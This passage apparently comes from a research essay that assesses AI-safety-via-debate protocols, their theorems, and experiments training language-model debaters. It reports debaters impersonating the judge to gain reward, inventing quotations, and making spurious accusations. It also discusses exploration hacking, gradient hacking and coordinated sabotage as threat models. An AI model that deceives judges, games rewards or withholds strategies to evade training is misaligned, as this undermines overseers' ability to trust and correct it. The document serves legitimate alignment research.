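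However, a dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a true claim, by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. The combined answer is wrong only if the answers for at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If the claim requires all q subclaims to be true, one wrong answer can make the combined answer wrong, so ρ is q.

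The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the last. If ρ is 4 and Bob misstates the main claim's probability by 0.8, he can stay consistent only if he is wrong about some subclaim by at least 0.2. The stakes on that subclaim are four times as high, so an honest Alice who pursues it wins at least as much as she would have won from the original error, even if Bob spreads his error over many subclaims.

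The main theorem has two parts. Completeness says that if Alice knows a stable way to split the claim and can answer every subclaim, she can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. Soundness says that for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small error that shrinks as Bob gets larger. Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, even when her answer is true.

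The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in this theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three researchers found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computation as comparable to Alice's, but under their bound Bob may have to consult Alice's strategy on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² times, where n is the length of the question in bits. With six subclaims per round (q), three rounds (d), a 1,000-bit question and an η of 0.00008, this is about 2 × 10^18 times if the hidden constant is 1. This is an upper bound, so Bob might need far fewer. But the proof gives no way to find him, because it constructs him by gradient descent on the true answers to the subclaims, which nobody has.

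### Why the prover commits first

The equilibrium version of the theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the other player, Bob, responds to it. Honest answers do well for Alice against every possible Bob, so she loses nothing by committing to them. Bob has no strategy that does well against every Alice, because his probabilities in the proof depend on the specific Alice he faces.

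If players can mix strategies freely, the minimax theorem implies that the order in which they commit doesn't matter. The order can matter here because Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers single strategies of limited size, and pairs of such strategies may have no ordinary equilibrium. For training, they recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always learns against something close to a best response.

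### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and gives a definite answer to each. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with higher probability for those that matter more, and the debate continues on it. After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim.

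If Alice falsely says that two thirds of the studies support a claim, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the studies she counts as support, so a random pick among them finds an error with probability at least 1/4. Over d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−d), or 1/64 when ρ is 4 and d is 3. In 293 such debates, he catches it at least once with 99% probability. Alice's argument about the ten intervals has a sensitivity of 10, so it fails immediately under a limit of 4.

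Honesty is now each player's best strategy whatever the other does, so nobody has to commit first. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, whereas the guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Bob never has to know which subclaim is false. In the formal model, he only solves a linear program and draws a random number, which ordinary code can do without training.

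Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, any protocol that is right 99% of the time on such an argument needs at least 63 human judgements. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals q, and random checks need no fewer human judgements than checking the entire tree. Mathematical proofs have this form, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs that a computer can check.

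The first premise therefore holds for questions with stable arguments if the judge is reliable. The second holds only if Alice can find such an argument and answer all its subclaims. The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate requires this on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where ε sets the permitted error rate. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.02, Alice can lack a suitable argument on at most about one question in 12,800. No one has shown how many important questions have stable arguments.

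Both premises also depend on the human judge. The theorems assume the judge is always right, or at least defines what is right. Buhl and colleagues published a safety case in 2025, a structured argument that a debate-trained research agent won't cause serious harm. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure. Random mistakes should average out over training, but shared biases won't. They also worry that a debater could define a term differently in different branches of an argument. A judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose the inconsistency.

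### Whether training finds the equilibrium

The safety case includes the claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither model could gain much by switching to any other policy. Buhl and colleagues divide it into three subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence they propose | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient models exist that form such an equilibrium | A mathematical proof for the protocol | It is unclear whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the debaters |
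| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Further training brings little gain, and outputs look reasonable | A plateau doesn't rule out a better strategy that is very different |
| The local equilibrium is close to a global one | Algorithms find Stackelberg equilibria quickly when a table holds the game | A language model's strategies don't fit in a table |

The evidence for the third subclaim is weak, as the paper acknowledges. An algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the table is no help if a single 100-bit message gives the table 2^100 rows. The paper also says that debate may be especially slow to learn, because a model that knows something by intuition may need a very large tree of arguments to defend it.

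There is no good evidence that gradient descent avoids poor local optima. A general proof isn't available either, because a polynomial-time learner for all succinct games would solve every problem in NP. Any proof would have to rely on a special property of debate or of the questions being debated, and nobody has identified a sufficient one.

Their main concern is exploration hacking. For example, a Bob who wanted certain lies to succeed might never make the argument that exposes them, so training would never reinforce it. His reward would level off, which would look like convergence. They call it a hunch that exploration hacking is the main failure mode, and leave the evidence for it blank. They also assume the system isn't capable enough for gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training.

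To rule out exploration hacking, a developer would need what they call an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more. They suggest training a second model to predict the returns from further exploration, or sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward is available. They also suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If Alice's reward barely falls, she probably wasn't relying on Bob to hold back. They don't think any of these methods gives a robust guarantee yet.

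This leaves the third premise without a proof and without a reliable test. The remaining evidence comes from experiments.

### Experiments with trained debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the first experiment in which debate training clearly helped the judge. An attempt in 2023 had found no significant gain. Two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small language model, argued for different answers to a question about a short story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the passages they quoted. During self-play, the program sampled two alternatives for each speech by one side, continued the debate from both, and trained the model to prefer the one the judge found more convincing.

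The model's estimated win rate against an average checkpoint rose from 31% to 67% over training, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When the researchers instead trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, accuracy didn't improve. Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge was right in 77% of debates, compared with 68% when it heard only one side.

Most of that difference doesn't come from debaters refuting each other. The judge reached 75% accuracy when it read speeches for both sides by models that never saw each other's arguments, and debates with one speech per side were as accurate as those with two. The theory relies on an opponent who finds the flaw in a false argument, and this experiment gives little evidence that the debaters did so. The difference more likely arises because the correct answer has better quotations to support it. The trained debaters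 quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had at the start of training.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests debate on competition-style mathematics, where Alice has to find the answer herself. Alice submits a solution, Bob criticises it in about 100 words, and a judge decides whether the final answer is correct. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both Alice and Bob, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judges and doesn't learn. The judge votes eight times on each solution. Alice's reward is her share of the votes, and Bob's is the rest. Training never uses the true answers, so the researchers can use them to measure accuracy.

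Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable, and Alice's accuracy held up for much longer. Her peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

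The researchers also played Alice and Bob from different stages of training against each other. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first 25%, after which results were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. This supports the claim of a local equilibrium, but it is much weaker evidence for a global one because every opponent came from the same training run. Debate also stopped short of the most accurate strategy the network could learn, since the same network reached 77.3% accuracy when it trained on true answers. Either training failed to find that strategy or the judge didn't reward it.

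Some evidence suggests that the judge was part of the problem. Without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think training will teach the players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. When they trained Bob separately using the true answers, he quickly learned to recognise correct solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. With a judge like this, the first premise can fail even if training works perfectly.

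The researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, as a mild test of whether training can overcome bad intentions. Her accuracy started much lower than it did without that instruction but eventually reached about the same peak, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This result doesn't guarantee exploration, since a prompt is easier to override than a learned goal, and a model that deliberately withholds strategies is a different kind of threat.

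Other results from 2026 are mixed. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics and also saw Alice's accuracy rise, but Bob learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticism. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* approximates training by sampling many responses and keeping the most successful. A critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through self-play added little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used no training, found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The type of judge may matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the contrast in its title, and most training experiments so far have used weaker AI models as judges.

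None of these experiments used prover-estimator debate or random checks, and none measured exploitability. They show that training against an opponent can make answers modestly more accurate, but not that the players are near an equilibrium covered by any existing theorem.

### How close is close enough

For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if neither player can gain more than α by deviating, where

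α < ε/ρ^(d+1)

For stability ρ = 4, depth d = 3 and ε = 0.02, α must be below 0.02/256, or about 0.00008, to guarantee that Alice is right over 90% of the time. The stakes in the final round are 1, so the players have to be within about a hundredth of a percent of optimal play.

In the exploitability measurements described earlier, no trained network met that limit in a game of comparable difficulty. Rudolph and colleagues reported exploitabilities of 0.14 and 0.20 for two small board games, roughly 2,000 times the limit, and even exact counterfactual regret minimization failed to meet it in three of four games. A debate in ordinary language has far more information sets than any of these games.

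The table shows how the requirement changes with ρ and d. The last column gives the number of debates that Li and colleagues' protocol needs to catch a false answer with 99% probability.

| ρ | d | Largest permitted α for 90% accuracy | Debates with random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.001 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.001 | 35 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.00008 | 293 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.00001 | about 4,700 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.000000005 | about 4.8 million |

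The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so players that don't meet the limit may still answer correctly, but their developer can't cite the theorem as a guarantee that they will.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a developer can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff. In the example above, an honest Alice with stable arguments earns at least 1/256, or 0.0039, so a lower payoff means something has gone wrong. A higher payoff is reassuring only if Bob is close to a best response. By the soundness theorem, some Bob holds a dishonest Alice below the threshold, but the Bob that training produced may be much weaker, and an Alice who lies to a weak Bob can earn more than an honest one.

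The payoff is also hard to measure precisely enough. An Alice who is right 90% of the time can earn at most about 0.0036 against a good Bob, only 0.0003 less than an honest Alice. If payoffs vary from debate to debate with a standard deviation of 0.1, estimating the average to within 0.0001 takes about a million debates, each ending in a human judgement.

With random checks, more human effort lets the guarantee tolerate a larger duality gap. Suppose Alice scores 1 if Bob doesn't catch her and 0 if he does, and that she gives wrong answers 10% of the time. In a single debate with ρ = 4 and d = 3, Bob may catch only 1/64 of those errors, so the gap could be as small as 0.0016. If Alice has to win 293 debates in a row on each question, Bob can catch 99% of her errors, and the gap is at least 0.099. A developer who could show that the gap is below 0.099 would then know that Alice is wrong less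 than 10% of the time.

Each question requires 293 human judgements, and they have to be extremely reliable. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims, an honest Alice loses at least one of the 293 debates about 95% of the time. The developer would have to allow some losses and run many more debates to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

The fourth premise is therefore far from holding for prover-estimator debate in its current form, unless the arguments are shallow and very stable. It is much more plausible for repeated random checks, but only with expensive judges that are almost never wrong.

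### Good relative to each other

A common reply is that debaters don't have to play near-optimally, only be well matched. Buhl and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go. A single game follows one path through an enormous tree of possible moves, but it is still evidence of who is stronger, because good players anticipate the paths they don't take. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this view, since their Bob was far from perfect but good enough to stop Alice from impersonating the judge.

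The reply has a second strength. Exploitability matters in Go because a hostile opponent can search for weaknesses. In debate, Bob only has to stop Alice, who is only as good at deception as training has made her, so a weakness in Bob does no harm if she never finds it.

But well-matched players can share a blind spot, as KataGo's losses to a crude adversary showed. Alice and Bob are often the same network, so if one misses a flaw, the other probably will too, and then neither is rewarded for finding it. Obfuscated arguments are worse, because Alice can benefit from a flaw that she can't find. Bob's equal ability doesn't help him then, unless the rules of the debate account for his uncertainty.

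Each side is right about a different claim. A developer who wants more accurate answers than the alternatives provide needs only a Bob who catches many of Alice's mistakes, and experiments can show whether he does. But to cite a theorem as proof that Alice is right at least 90% of the time, the developer has to bound the duality gap. Accuracy on questions with known answers can't replace that bound, because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check directly. While the exploitability of trained debaters is unknown, the theorem is a good reason to choose one set of rules over another, but it implies nothing about any particular model's answers.

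Researchers could narrow the gap by training a new Bob against a frozen Alice, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, and publishing how much her payoff falls. As with any trained adversary, the result could disprove a claim of equilibrium but not prove one. The test might take little computation, since attacking Go programs took far less than training them.

### Keeping the guarantee after training

The fifth premise can fail even if training ends at an equilibrium. The theorem for prover-estimator debate concerns an average over a fixed distribution of questions. If users ask different questions, or if the model can tell that training is over, its accuracy may fall.

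Under Buhl and colleagues' plan for continued training, the agent does research in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours at a time. Every action is debated to judge whether it is the right next step, and the developer regularly updates the model on the results. Before anyone uses the final paper, a separately trained version of the model debates its accuracy several times, and the paper must pass every debate. The data centre then resets so errors can't build up from one run to the next.

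This deals with gradual changes in the questions, but errors made before the next update still count. The plan therefore suits only settings where a small number of mistakes can't be catastrophic. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors are coordinated and as harmful as possible. If the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and the guarantee allows errors in 10% of them, the setting has to withstand about 100 coordinated acts of sabotage. They say this part of the argument fails for more dangerous deployments.

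Random checks offer a more direct solution, because they can test the answer a user is about to rely on. Li and colleagues' bound on catching a false answer holds whatever strategy Alice uses, so it doesn't matter whether she has converged, whether the developer deployed her last iterate, or whether the question resembles those in training. If she is badly trained, she loses debates, and the user gets no answer but isn't misled. The fifth premise is then unnecessary, and the third and fourth are unnecessary for safety. Self-play is only a way of producing answers that pass the checks. Random checks still require a stable argument, a reliable judge and enough judgements for every question, and no one has yet tested them with trained models.
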